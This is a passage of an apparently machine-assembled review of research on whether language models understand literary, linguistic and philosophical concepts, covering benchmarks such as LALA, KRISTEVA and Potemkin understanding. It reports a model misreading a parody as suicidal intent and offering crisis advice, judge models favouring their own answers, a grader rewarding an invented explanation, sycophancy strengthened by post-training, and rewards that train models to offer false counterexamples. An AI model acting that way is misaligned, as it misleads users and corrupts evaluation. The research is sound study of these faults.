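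Opus's leniency suggests that its checking is weak as well. It rejected 40% of the 60 shared cases, while the average human rejected 68%. The published results combine the two questions, so Opus could have accepted more cases because it misread definitions, which would be a checkable failure, or because it has a broader idea of what counts as a game or an accusation. The first would support the missing-understanding explanation much more than the second.

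Opus may also have favoured its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, all eight model judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. In the Counterexample Game, Opus's verdicts on its own and other models' counterexamples can be roughly compared in the first round, because every chain for a concept began with the same definition. Opus accepted 69% of its own first counterexamples and 48% of the other three models'.

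That gap could simply mean that Opus wrote better counterexamples, since two of the other models were older and weaker. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that a judge may approve its own bad answers because the questions are hard, and recommends comparing how it treats those answers with how it treats equally bad ones from a similar model. The human raters saw only Opus's counterexamples, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

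Opus is much more consistent on simpler tasks. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked each of ten models for an example of a concept, then asked the same model whether its example was valid. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Opus 4.5 scored 0.91 when asked for a valid example and 0.74 when asked for an invalid one. So Opus probably rejects so many of its own counterexamples more because the game is hard than because it generally tends to contradict itself.

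Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, though. In a medical test, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models were more likely to reproduce mistakes that doctors had confirmed. A model that misunderstands a concept in the same way when writing and when judging will mark its own errors as correct.

Tests of older models give more direct evidence of missing understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly, but even after a correct definition they failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given constraints. For example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, said that it didn't rhyme.

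Comparing two of the models in that study gives a rough test of reasoning training, because DeepSeek built the reasoning model R1 on the same base model as V3. R1 contradicted itself less when judging its own examples, scoring 0.04 against V3's 0.13 on a scale where 0 means no self-contradiction and 1 means no better than chance. But R1 was no better at producing correct examples, and it was worse at editing them, failing 52% of the time against 36% for V3. The extra training may have made R1 more consistent without making it better at applying the concepts.

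### Counterexamples that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can check counterexamples, so researchers can test how training affects a model's ability to produce them. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) created false claims by removing one condition from undergraduate theorems. For each claim, a program checks whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and breaks the conclusion. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate correct counterexamples, then trained it further using the program's result as the reward.

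Imitation mostly taught the model the form of a counterexample. On 201 false claims, its success rate rose only from 30% to 35%, which is within the margin of error, while the share of answers that met the remaining conditions but didn't contradict the conclusion rose from 1% to 31%. Like the rural family, these mathematical cases fit the claim without refuting it.

The trained model also produced supposed counterexamples to true theorems. Given prompts in the same style as in training, it classified none of 347 true theorems as true. The original model had classified 27% as true, and most of its failures came from running out of space before reaching a verdict. When asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, the imitation-trained model labelled 70% of them false.

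Rewarding the model only for breaking the conclusion, whether or not its answer met the remaining conditions, undid much of the damage. Averaged over four training runs, the model then found counterexamples to 46% of the false claims and recognised 66% of the true theorems. When it also got partial credit for meeting the remaining conditions, it found counterexamples to a similar 49% of the false claims but recognised only 33% of the true theorems. Under that scheme, a wrong counterexample usually scored better than declining to give one. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also improved a model's counterexamples by training it on ones that proof-checking software had verified. Their model succeeded on the first try 47% to 74% more often than the strongest model they compared it with.

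These results show that training can make a model offer counterexamples that don't work, and that a different reward can correct this. They don't show that Opus's training, which is not public, had the same effect. Six commercial models from Google and DeepSeek found counterexamples to only 42% to 58% of the false claims used by Zouak and colleagues, so ordinary mathematical training hasn't solved the problem for larger models.

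Developers could apply part of the method to philosophy by writing definitions with precise conditions and rewarding a model for correctly judging whether a case meets them. This would train the checkable half of the Counterexample Game without requiring anyone to decide whether make-believe is a game. Human raters could then test whether the model proposes fewer cases like the rural family when it looks for counterexamples to definitions written in ordinary language.

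## Expert questions on literature, language and logic

A reader can often check a claim in literary criticism by opening the book. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) collects 236 open-ended questions from experts in linguistics and literary studies, each with an ideal answer. The questions cover logic, grammar, word meanings, literary passages and the history of texts. Seventeen models answered them, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Human assessors gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points based on its accuracy, its relevance and how fully it covered the ideal answer.

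The models also answered about ten reworded versions of 222 of the questions. Two language models graded these answers: GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also one of the 17 under test, and Qwen3 14B, a small open model. The human and automated scores are therefore for different answers, and often for slightly different questions.

### Othello before his jealousy

One question asks how a speech in the third act of *Othello* shows Othello's jealous suspicion. His wife, Desdemona, has just asked him to forgive Cassio, his disgraced lieutenant. As she leaves, Othello says to himself, "Excellent wretch!" He swears that he loves her and adds, "when I love thee not, / Chaos is come again." The ideal answer explains that Othello has no jealous suspicion yet and that "wretch" is a term of tenderness here.

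Anyone can check the order of events in Folger Shakespeare Library's *Othello*, which numbers the play's lines in one sequence. Iago mutters "Ha, I like not that" at line 1640, as Cassio hurries away from Desdemona. Othello's speech begins at line 1703. Iago starts asking about Cassio at line 1708, warns Othello against jealousy at 1798 and tells him to watch his wife with Cassio at 1831. At line 1868, Othello still says he thinks Desdemona honest.

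Human readers also make the mistake in the question. In *Shakespearean Tragedy*, Bradley (1905) complained of readers who think Iago's muttered remark makes Othello suspicious at once. He took the line about chaos to mean that chaos would return if Othello ever stopped loving Desdemona. To readers puzzled by the present tense of "is come", he pointed out that Shakespeare's Venus says "black Chaos comes again" of Adonis's death before she knows that he is dead. He attributed the speech's note of insecurity to an excess of joy. Bradley went too far in claiming that Othello had totally forgotten Iago's remark, since Othello quotes it back to Iago 25 lines later. By then, though, Iago has begun to hint again.

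Samuel Johnson's notes on *Othello* (1765) complicate the ideal answer. He explained "wretch" as a word of the "softest and fondest tenderness", as the ideal answer does, but in his next note he paraphrased "when I love thee not" as "When my love is for a moment suspended by suspicion". The text shows that nobody has accused Desdemona by this point, and it leaves little room for jealousy, but whether Othello feels a moment's unease is a matter of interpretation. A model that found suspicion in the speech might be repeating Johnson, whose notes are free to read online, so the mistake would be weak evidence that the model cannot follow a plot.

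The human assessors gave the 17 answers 10 of a possible 34 points, so at least seven answers earned nothing and at most five earned full marks. The paper reports the scores but not the answers, so a low score could mean that a model accepted the jealousy, or that it rejected the jealousy but missed the tenderness. Asking separately whether anyone has accused Desdemona before this speech would show whether the model knew the plot but failed to use it. Models can also fail this way on everyday questions that contain false assumptions.

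### Hamlet as a chatbot

Another question presents Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten as a chatbot response. A good answer must explain how the new style changes the speech's meaning and makes it a parody. A reader can confirm from the play that the words are not Shakespeare's, but cannot use it to check what makes a parody work, so most of the question calls for judgement.

The human assessors gave all 17 answers zero. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, treated the passage as a possible expression of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice. Sol also graded the 170 answers to the reworded versions. It gave 168 of them zero and the other two partial credit, for a total of 2 out of 340 points. Qwen gave the same 170 answers a total of 97 points.

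A question on which every answer scores zero reveals nothing about which models are better at literary style. It may also have an unusually demanding ideal answer. Several other questions show how far the graders could differ:

| Question | Humans | Sol | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Othello's speech shows jealousy | 29.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Hamlet's soliloquy as a chatbot response | 0.0% | 0.6% | 28.5% |
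| A passage of Kant altered to include "genome" | 50.0% | 19.1% | 41.9% |
| An argument that shifts from past to future tense | 50.0% | 52.6% | 62.6% |
| What "Drop the lore man" means | 11.8% | 43.5% | 36.2% |

Sol and Qwen differed by about 2 points on the *Othello* question and 28 on the *Hamlet* one. This is consistent with graders agreeing more easily where the text supplies the standard, but two questions are weak evidence. They also differed by 23 points on the Kant passage, whose alteration is easy to check once someone has noticed it, because Kant died more than a century before anyone used the word "genome".

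Rewording the questions may explain part of the difference between the human and automated scores. One new version of the Kant question added a request to state the conditions for counting as a natural purpose, which directs attention to Kant's concept and away from the intruding word. The *Othello* scores could have fallen for a similar reason.

Averages over many questions are more dependable than scores on single questions. The human assessors and Sol agreed on which model was better in 132 of the 136 possible pairs. But Foster and colleagues found that, question by question, the two sets of scores differed by at least one point out of two in 20.7% of cases. Only one person scored each answer in the first run, so the study has no measure of how closely human assessors would have agreed with each other. That person could also see the model's name.

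### Logic, literature and hidden changes

On the 222 questions used in both runs, the models averaged 45.3% in logic, 39.2% in linguistics and 36.9% in textuality, a category that includes literary analysis and the study of historical texts. They averaged 35.1% on literary analysis alone. The lowest of these averages was 25.4%, on questions with misleading premises or deliberately altered wording.

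Better results in logic fit the training-signal explanation, but they would also appear if the logic questions were easier. The literary average has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, because the comparison included only 40 literary questions and scores on individual questions ranged from 0% to 88%.

Another reason the categories are hard to compare is that a question can belong to several, and its score covers the whole answer. The *Othello* question counts towards literary analysis, word meaning, discourse analysis and pragmatics (the study of how people convey more than their words literally mean), so one misunderstanding of the play lowers four averages. In logic, 31 of the 41 questions on argumentation also count as propositional logic, so high scores in both are largely the same result reported twice.

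Seven of the questions concern syllogisms. Models averaged 61% on the three without misleading premises or altered wording, and 21% on the four with them, which include the Kant passage. In these questions, the hidden fault seems to matter more than the subject. However, models averaged 45% on the six other logic questions with misleading premises or altered wording, the same as on logic as a whole. Such traps evidently vary widely in difficulty, and these groups are too small to show which kind models miss.

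The average over 17 models includes small models and base models, so it is a poor guide to how the best models perform. Claude Fable 5 scored highest with 72.3%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.9%. The best open model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 51.1%. Foster and colleagues also broke each answer down by the skills the question involved and reported how often models earned full credit for each skill.

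| Models | Logic | Linguistics | Textuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three proprietary models | 73.3% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Twelve open post-trained models | 47.1% | 34.1% | 27.4% |
| Two base models | At most 3.1% | At most 3.1% | At most 3.1% |

The proprietary models did much better than the open models in every category, but the gap between logic and textuality was similar for both groups, at about 21 points for the proprietary models and 20 for the open ones. Weak models therefore don't explain the gap. The leading models still earned full credit about half the time in their weakest category, so the gap doesn't show that they are bad at interpreting texts.

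### Relevant but inaccurate

Sol also scored the three criteria separately. Most answers stayed on topic but left out the main points or got them wrong. In literary analysis, the answers averaged 83.7% for relevance, 36.9% for accuracy and 27.6% for coverage of the ideal answer. For questions with misleading premises or altered wording, the averages were 85.1%, 44.8% and 22.4%.

This looks like a measure of hollowness. If Sol had given only full marks or none for relevance and accuracy, the averages would imply that between 47% and 63% of the literary answers were relevant but inaccurate. The lower figure is the difference between the two averages, and the upper one is the share of inaccurate answers. Sol also gave partial marks, so this range is only a rough guide.

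But a relevant answer can be shallow. "Othello says this because he suspects Cassio" is relevant but wrong, and nobody would call it profound. None of the three criteria measures whether an answer seems insightful, so counting every relevant but inaccurate answer as hollow would include many plain mistakes.

Low coverage is even weaker evidence, because everything in an incomplete answer can be correct. In the question about a shift of tense, 13 of the 17 original answers earned partial credit. Models often identified the pattern of the argument but did not explain why the change from past to future mattered.

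Even a low accuracy score may reflect an unexpected answer rather than a false one. About 50 of the ideal answers were only examples of a possible correct answer, and in those cases graders had to assess the response against the original question. A grader who relied too heavily on the example could mark a good alternative reading as inaccurate. This matters more for literary questions than for most logic questions, because a passage often supports several readings.

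Some answers failed because they allowed only one interpretation. In one exchange, a speaker says there is a lot of backstory to tell, and someone replies, "Drop the lore man." In casual speech, "drop" can mean either share the story or leave it out. DeepSeek R1's answer used the second meaning and described the listener as impatient. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer used the first, described the listener as friendly and dismissed the alternative. The exchange doesn't establish either attitude. These answers are closer to being hollow than an answer with a wrong date, because they present a guess about someone's state of mind as fact.

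A clearer case is the open model GPT-OSS 120B's explanation of a joke. Rob, who is wearing a bright blue shirt, gives Jane a gardener's telephone number from memory. She asks where he got this number, and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke depends on "number" also meaning an eye-catching piece of clothing. The model said that Rob had bought a vinyl record and given Jane the track number of a song about a gardener. Its answer has the form of an analysis, with two meanings and a link between them, but it invented the record and the song.

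Sol gave this explanation zero, but Qwen gave it full marks despite having been given the correct explanation. Preference training with a grader like Qwen would reward inventions of this kind, as the training-signal explanation supposes. But one bad grade doesn't show that such rewards shaped GPT-OSS. Qwen may also have lacked the skill to judge the answer, in which case the bad training signal would have come from the grader's lack of understanding.

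A tester could measure hollowness more directly by asking some readers to rate how insightful an answer seems before they see the passage, then asking others to check its claims against the passage. Answers with high ratings but few supported claims would be hollow, while short wrong answers would probably get low ratings. Multiple-choice answers would be easier to check, but the options would show the model the correct reading and remove most of the prose that creates the impression of depth.

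### From base model to literary critic

LALA's clearest result is the gap between base and post-trained models. The table gives scores on the 222 shared questions, again using Sol's grades for the reworded ones.

| Family and grader | Base model | Ordinary post-trained model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V3 Base, V3, R1), humans | 2.7% | 40.5% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek, Sol | 7.9% | 34.6% | 38.1% |
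| Ministral 3 14B (Base, Instruct, Reasoning), humans | 2.5% | 34.9% | 29.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B, Sol | 7.5% | 27.9% | 19.3% |

Foster and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that post-training adds linguistic skills piecemeal, so a model learns behaviour that supports some kinds of interpretation without gaining a general ability that carries over to others. They also write that post-training makes linguistic knowledge "accessible and usable", which suggests instead that the base model already had the knowledge. In that case, it would have scored low because it hadn't learned to answer questions. It would have lacked the understanding only if post-training added the skill itself.

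The test cannot separate these possibilities, because a base model continues text and may follow a question about *Othello* with more exam questions instead of an answer. Foster and colleagues also gave the base models different prompts and a shorter answer limit. Missing answers explain little of the gap. Ministral's base model left 22 of the 236 original questions blank, but both base models scored only 2.9% on the questions that every model answered.

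Such practical details can easily affect a score. *Ministral 3 14B Reasoning* produced no readable answer in 35.5% of its attempts at the reworded questions, which made it appear weaker than the Instruct version. With those failures left out, it scored 29.8% under Sol's grading on questions where it gave at least one usable answer, compared with 28.3% for the Instruct version.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. It gives base and post-trained versions of five models exactly the same prompts and takes a single letter as the answer, so only the models' learned parameters differ. The prompts contain misleading cues, such as a hint towards a wrong answer. Only one of the base models, Qwen2.5-7B, followed these cues about as often as post-trained models do. A similar test with LALA could give a base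 model two readings of Othello's speech and record which one it chooses.

That comparison would also test whether post-training makes models more willing to accept the jealousy in the question. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another, in Llama-3.1-8B. Post-training hardly changed the heads that retrieve an answer, but it strengthened those that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. In the ten strongest of the early opinion heads, the average effect rose from 0.051 to 0.116. This exaggerates the change because those heads were chosen for their strength after training. A slope of 1.33 across the early heads suggests an increase of about a third. The heads existed before post-training, which strengthened a tendency the model already had.

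Results from whole answers are less consistent. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), most base models followed a contradictory belief in the prompt at least as often as their post-trained versions. Qwen3-8B was an exception, whose post-trained version agreed with the stated belief 18.1% more than its base version. A model that accepts Othello's jealousy may therefore have learned to be agreeable in post-training, or it may be continuing a text in which the jealousy is taken for granted.

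The claim that skills arrive piecemeal also relies on the uneven scores across categories. The base models scored close to zero in every category, so it is impossible to tell whether their knowledge was already uneven. If a base model knew more logic than literary history, post-training that only taught it to answer questions would produce the same uneven scores.

Foster and colleagues also report no significant association between a model's size and its number of partial-credit answers. That number is a poor measure of skill, because an improving model turns zeros into partial credit and partial credit into full marks, and the two changes can cancel out. When the proprietary models are included at their estimated sizes, larger models tended to earn more full marks (a correlation of 0.70). There was no significant association among the 14 open models, but that group includes DeepSeek's base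 model, which has 671 billion parameters and scored 2.7%. Its low score reflects its lack of post-training more than its size.

A better test would be to train a model on one skill and measure others. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand what speakers imply, reports almost no change in other subjects. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.28% to 55.17% on a test of truthfulness and from 97.4% to 97.0% on a set of math problems. This is compatible with piecemeal learning, but the tests were meant to detect harm to the model's other abilities, and the math score had almost no room to rise. Testing the trained model on irony in novels or altered quotations would be more informative.

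DeepSeek's models offer some evidence that skills learned in one area can carry over to others. R1, the reasoning model built on the same base as V3, scored 8.6 points higher than V3 with the human assessors and 3.5 points higher with Sol. But R1's other training also differed from V3's, and the two versions of Ministral did about equally well once failed answers were excluded. An experiment like the one by Yin and colleagues could show whether practice in logic helps a model with literary questions, such as noticing that Othello is not yet jealous.

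## Finding devices, passages and quotations that support a reading

A single score for a whole answer, like the scores Foster and colleagues gave for the question about *Othello*, doesn't show which part of a reading went wrong. Other researchers have separated the smaller tasks a reading depends on, such as naming a device or finding the passage that supports a claim.

### What a text can settle

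In Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem". The streets she finds are ordinary, without the gold and precious stones of the city in the Book of Revelation. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) uses the passage to illustrate how critics can disagree about a reading and still agree on whether the evidence supports it.

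A reader with the story and a Bible can check the comparison's wording, its source, and that the narrator makes it. The story doesn't settle whether the image points mainly to Madam Bæk's approaching death or gently makes fun of her for inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen, and the image may do both. Hershcovich and colleagues therefore want evaluators to judge three things separately: whether an answer contains identifiable errors, such as invented evidence or a misattributed statement; how well the evidence supports the reading; and how plausible the reading is. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether scholars' judgements of support are reliable enough for evaluating models.

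Some devices are easier to check than others. Asyndeton is the omission of conjunctions, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered", and a reader can confirm it by seeing that the conjunctions are missing. Irony depends on what a speaker means, so two careful readers may disagree about whether a passage is ironic.

### Close reading as multiple choice

In *KRISTEVA*, Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) turned students' close readings into 1,331 multiple-choice questions. Close reading is the detailed analysis of how a text's language and form produce its meaning. The researchers collected 49 exam essays from an introductory university course on world literature and excluded those with marks below 80%. GPT-4o extracted the devices, contexts and explanations each student had given, and o1-preview wrote the wrong options for most questions.

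The questions cover three stages of close reading, in which students identify stylistic features and explain their purpose, choose relevant historical, cultural or biographical context, and then connect the features to the context. The 19 models scored between 49.7% and 69.7% overall, compared with about 25% for guessing. The best was Phi-4, which has only 14 billion parameters. Weighted by the number of questions, its scores averaged 73% for stylistic features, 63% for context and 61% for connecting them. Its scores varied much more within each stage than between stages, as the table shows. The human readers were three doctoral students in the humanities, who answered a subset of the questions.

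| Task | Phi-4 | Human average | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stylistic features** | | | |
| Name the device in a passage | 49.3% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| Locate a named device | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Identify its elements | 83.3% | 67.3% | 91.7% |
| Explain its purpose | 67.5% | 60.7% | 71.4% |
| Choose the most significant device | 62.3% | 28.8% | 75.0% |
| Explain its significance | 75.6% | 58.5% | 71.4% |
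| **Context** | | | |
| Choose the most relevant context | 64.7% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
| Choose the most significant context | 35.7% | 25.1% | 66.7% |
| Explain its significance | 76.3% | 78.9% | 100% |
| **Connecting the two** | | | |
| Match a device to a context | 37.9% | 52.8% | 71.4% |
| Explain the connection | 83.6% | 78.2% | 100% |

Sui and colleagues report that experienced readers beat the models on 10 of the 11 tasks. For each task, they compare the highest score among the three readers with the best model's score. This exaggerates the human lead because some tasks had very few questions. For example, the task on the most significant device had about one question per essay, and each reader saw questions from only three or six essays. Two of the three readers scored zero on it. Phi-4 scored higher than the average reader on seven tasks and overall (69.7% to 65.6%). The strongest reader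 scored 74.7% overall and beat Phi-4 on eight tasks.

Every model located a named device at least 81% of the time, but none named the device in a given passage more than 49.3% of the time. Phi-4 was better at explaining a device's purpose and significance than at naming it, although naming is easier to check and takes less judgement. If training had improved only the skills that are easy to check, we would expect Phi-4 to be better at naming.

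The wrong options probably explain part of this result. For the naming questions, Sui and colleagues got them by asking o1-preview for three other devices that "might also appear" in the same place. A line of verse can contain both a metaphor and alliteration, so an option marked wrong may still be true of the text. Humans averaged 57.1%, so many of these questions were probably ambiguous or hard. For the explanation questions, the correct option came from a student's essay and another model wrote the wrong ones, so a model could sometimes have picked the right answer because the others were less convincing.

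The last stage shows a similar gap between matching and explaining. Phi-4 chose the device that a piece of context helps explain only 37.9% of the time, but when it was given the device and context together, it chose the expected explanation 83.6% of the time. A model with this weakness could write fluently about how a historical event helps explain a metaphor without being able to tell which metaphor the event helps explain. Multiple-choice questions cannot show whether it would do this in an essay.

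Reasoning training brought no clear overall benefit. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 66.8% and the ordinary GPT-4o 67.5%, although o1-preview was the best model at matching devices to contexts, with 47.0%. Sui and colleagues suspect that Phi-4 benefited from textbook-like training data, but they did not test this by varying the data. Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models on these questions. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) covers a related task, picking out expressions that human readers had marked as novel. Large reasoning models outperformed models fine-tuned for this task, but it remained difficult. A reader's sense of novelty is also harder to check than the presence of a metaphor.

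### Supplying the missing quotation

*Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (Thai and Iyyer, 2025) tested whether models could find evidence in a whole novel, as a critic does, rather than choose it from four options. Each model received the full text of a novel and an excerpt of published criticism with a quotation removed, and had to return the missing passage in at most five consecutive sentences. The 292 test examples concern seven novels, including *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. One of the researchers, who has a degree in English literature and had read all seven novels, checked that each example was answerable.

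The same person then attempted 40 examples with a searchable copy of the novel, spending about 12 minutes on each, compared with 45 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives scores from the version of the test in which models explained their choice before making it.

| Reader | All 292 examples | The 40 examples with a human score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.0% | 47.5% |
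| o3 | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.1% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 22.5% |
| Human expert | – | 55.0% |

Gemini found 25 of the 40 passages and the human expert found 22, a difference too small to show which was better. (The paper's abstract gives the human score as 50%, but its results give 55%.) Progress between model generations is clearer, since Gemini gained 26 points from one version to the next. Reasoning training does not fully explain the ranking, because the non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 did as well as the reasoning model o3.

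In some examples the critic repeats words from the missing quotation, so a model could find the passage by matching words. Thai and Iyyer labelled 39 examples of close reading in which this tends to happen, and Gemini scored 79.5% on them. Without them, its score falls only slightly, to 158 of 253, or 62%. Memorization is harder to rule out, because the novels are in the public domain and the criticism may have been in the training data. The researchers identified examples where GPT-4 could supply part of the quotation without seeing the novel, but did not automatically exclude them.

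Longer answers may also raise the scores, since they are more likely to include the right sentence. On average, Gemini's answers were 3.0 times as long as the missing quotation, GPT-4.1's 4.8 times and the human expert's 2.1 times. Thai and Iyyer regard this as a failure to follow the length limit, but when the missing quotation is a single sentence, a model can return five sentences and still follow the instructions. Length doesn't explain Gemini's lead over GPT-4.1, whose answers were longer.

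One error concerns Roger Chillingworth, the wronged husband in *The Scarlet Letter*. The critic calls him a stooping, conventional villain, then quotes a description of "a writhing horror" twisting across his face. In the next sentence, this happens as he stands by the scaffold and recognises his wife, Hester Prynne. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 all chose a description of his small stature and uneven shoulders instead. The human expert also considered that passage, but chose the other because the critic's next words required something more melodramatic.

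Thai and Iyyer take this as a sign that models struggle with literary nuance, but part of the mistake is simpler, and a reader can check it without a theory of melodrama. The models chose a passage that describes what Hester notices about the man, whereas the critic refers to the moment when he recognises her.

In another example, the scoring program marked Gemini and the human expert wrong only because the critic had chosen an unusual quotation. The critic was discussing the trial of Justine in *Frankenstein*, where Elizabeth speaks in Justine's defence and the jury is unmoved. Gemini and the expert both chose the sentence describing the public's response to the speech, and that sentence supports much of the critic's argument. The critic had quoted Victor Frankenstein's remark that his imagination was "busy in scenes of evil and despair", to show that he was as preoccupied as the jury.

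A developer could use this task as a verifiable reward, because a program can compare the model's answer with the missing quotation. The *Frankenstein* example shows the risk that this reward would train the model to guess which passage a particular critic chose, and would penalise other good evidence. It would be safer to penalise only sentences that don't occur in the novel. Thai and Iyyer's program checks for these, but their published scores don't separate invented sentences from genuine ones that a model chose wrongly.

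### Defining a technique without recognising it

The Potemkin study by Mancoridis and colleagues offers some of the strongest evidence that models don't understand a checkable literary skill. The argument starts from how teachers test people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule those misunderstandings out. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone.

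They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to each text it counts as using the concept correctly and 0 to all others. The correct interpretation is f*. A set of questions S is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S must agree with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with f* on all of S but disagrees with it somewhere else. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

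The study builds its tests around the definition of a concept. The literary part covers 12 techniques, including the haiku, the Shakespearean sonnet and accismus, a feigned refusal of something one wants. After defining a technique, each model judged ten examples of it, five genuine and five false. Some of the examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Each model also wrote its own example and completed one with key words removed by the researchers.

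The next table gives the seven models' average error rates after a correct definition. The paper doubles the error rates for judging examples so that 100% means no better than chance. The table shows those rates before doubling, so guessing would produce 50%.

| Subject | Misjudged an example | Failed to write one | Failed to edit one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
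| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

These questions are short and stand alone, so essay length cannot be the cause of the errors. A model that can define asyndeton but misjudges simple examples seems to have learned what people write about the term without learning to apply it, as the missing-understanding explanation predicts.

The models were best at judging examples from game theory, the most mathematical of the three subjects, but worst at writing them, so the results don't divide neatly between more and less mathematical subjects. The writing tasks differed, though. In game theory, a program checked whether a table of payoffs met numerical conditions, while psychologists assessed the examples of biases.

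One objection is that the study did not test people. A student can memorise that an anapest is two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one and still misjudge a line of verse. If many people do this, a correct definition is a poor test of understanding for them too. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but these don't give an error rate for people. They also tried a stricter test, which required a correct definition and several correctly judged examples. Models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further examples, so the gap persists even when the test requires more than a definition.

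The writing test also measured whether models could follow instructions besides using the technique. Each literary prompt asked for an example with a given theme, a rule of form and a required word, for instance one about friendship that used dialogue and included "gravity". A model might understand a technique well and still fail because it broke a rule, such as one forbidding all adjectives. Each model also wrote only one example per technique, so GPT-4o's 25% literary failure rate represents 3 failures out of 12.

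Four of the 12 techniques (haiku, sonnet, slant rhyme and anapest) depend on syllables, stress or sound. Language models process text as tokens, which don't correspond neatly to syllables or sounds, so a model may be able to define slant rhyme without reliably detecting it. That would be a narrower failing than lacking the concept. Separate results for asyndeton, which a model can detect from the words alone, would help to distinguish the two.

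When the models judged their own examples of literary techniques, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 35% of cases and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in about 3%. GPT-4o's contradictions suggest that it sometimes failed to use relevant knowledge it had when writing, which fits the training-signal explanation better. o3-mini did not take the main test, so its low figure shows only that it was consistent.

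The models in the study are now old, but reasoning models may still have the problem. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), reasoning models sometimes accepted a falsified definition because they filled in the missing words from their own knowledge. Nobody seems to have tested whether feedback on a few literary techniques improves a model's recognition of others, so models may be weak at recognizing techniques only because they haven't been trained to do it.

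### Quotations in an essay

None of these tests measures how often a model misquotes a text in its own essays. Nobody seems to have published a count of invented or misattributed quotations in model-written criticism.

Several studies come close to testing this. In *ChatGPT versus human essayists*, Revell, Yeadon and colleagues had human markers grade essays on Old English poetry. The AI-written essays averaged 60.46 and those by first-year Oxford students 63.57. These marks don't show how many of the quotations are genuine, since an essay could earn a respectable mark for its structure while misquoting the poem. *The English Literature essay question in the age of AI* (2025) provides ChatGPT's answers to university essay questions, but the programs published with it measure things like readability and sentence length. Someone could check the quotations in these essays.

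The closest count is of references to academic publications. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 references from ten models against three scholarly databases. Depending on the model, between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references were invented. These rates don't necessarily apply to literary quotations, because a model has probably seen a famous line of *Hamlet* thousands of times and the details of an obscure article only once or twice, if at all. Quotations from little-known novels may be more like the obscure article.

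A false quotation can also come with a genuine reference. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) places this in the most severe of its three levels of fabrication, in which the publication exists and its details are correct but the text does not support the claim. Detecting it often requires the full text, which is less of an obstacle for criticism of older literature because the text is usually free to download.

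*'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's fiction, uses a program to search the King James Bible for four-word fragments of each quotation that a model attributes to it. An audit could use the same simple method.

Whether a search for fragments of a quotation catches a misquotation depends on how many fragments must match. "Alas, poor Yorick! I knew him well" is a popular misquotation of *Hamlet*, where the prince says "I knew him, Horatio". Of its four possible four-word fragments, the first three occur in the play and only "I knew him well" does not. A program that accepted any match would pass the misquotation, while one that required every fragment to match would catch it but also reject genuine quotations from an edition with different spelling. A search of this kind can't check whether the essay names the right speaker or places the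 line in the right scene, so a reader would have to.

A tester could also ask the model separately whether each false quotation is in the play. If the model answers yes, the tester can supply the full text and request the essay again. Accurate quotations in the new essay would suggest that the problem was poor memory of the wording, which is a much smaller failing than not understanding the play.

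Preference training may do little to correct such errors. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that a preference for one whole essay over another gives a model little information about whether the evidence, an assumption about context or an inference was at fault. Marking each quotation separately would give a more precise signal, and a program could do much of the marking for texts in the public domain.

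## False assumptions in requests for information and advice

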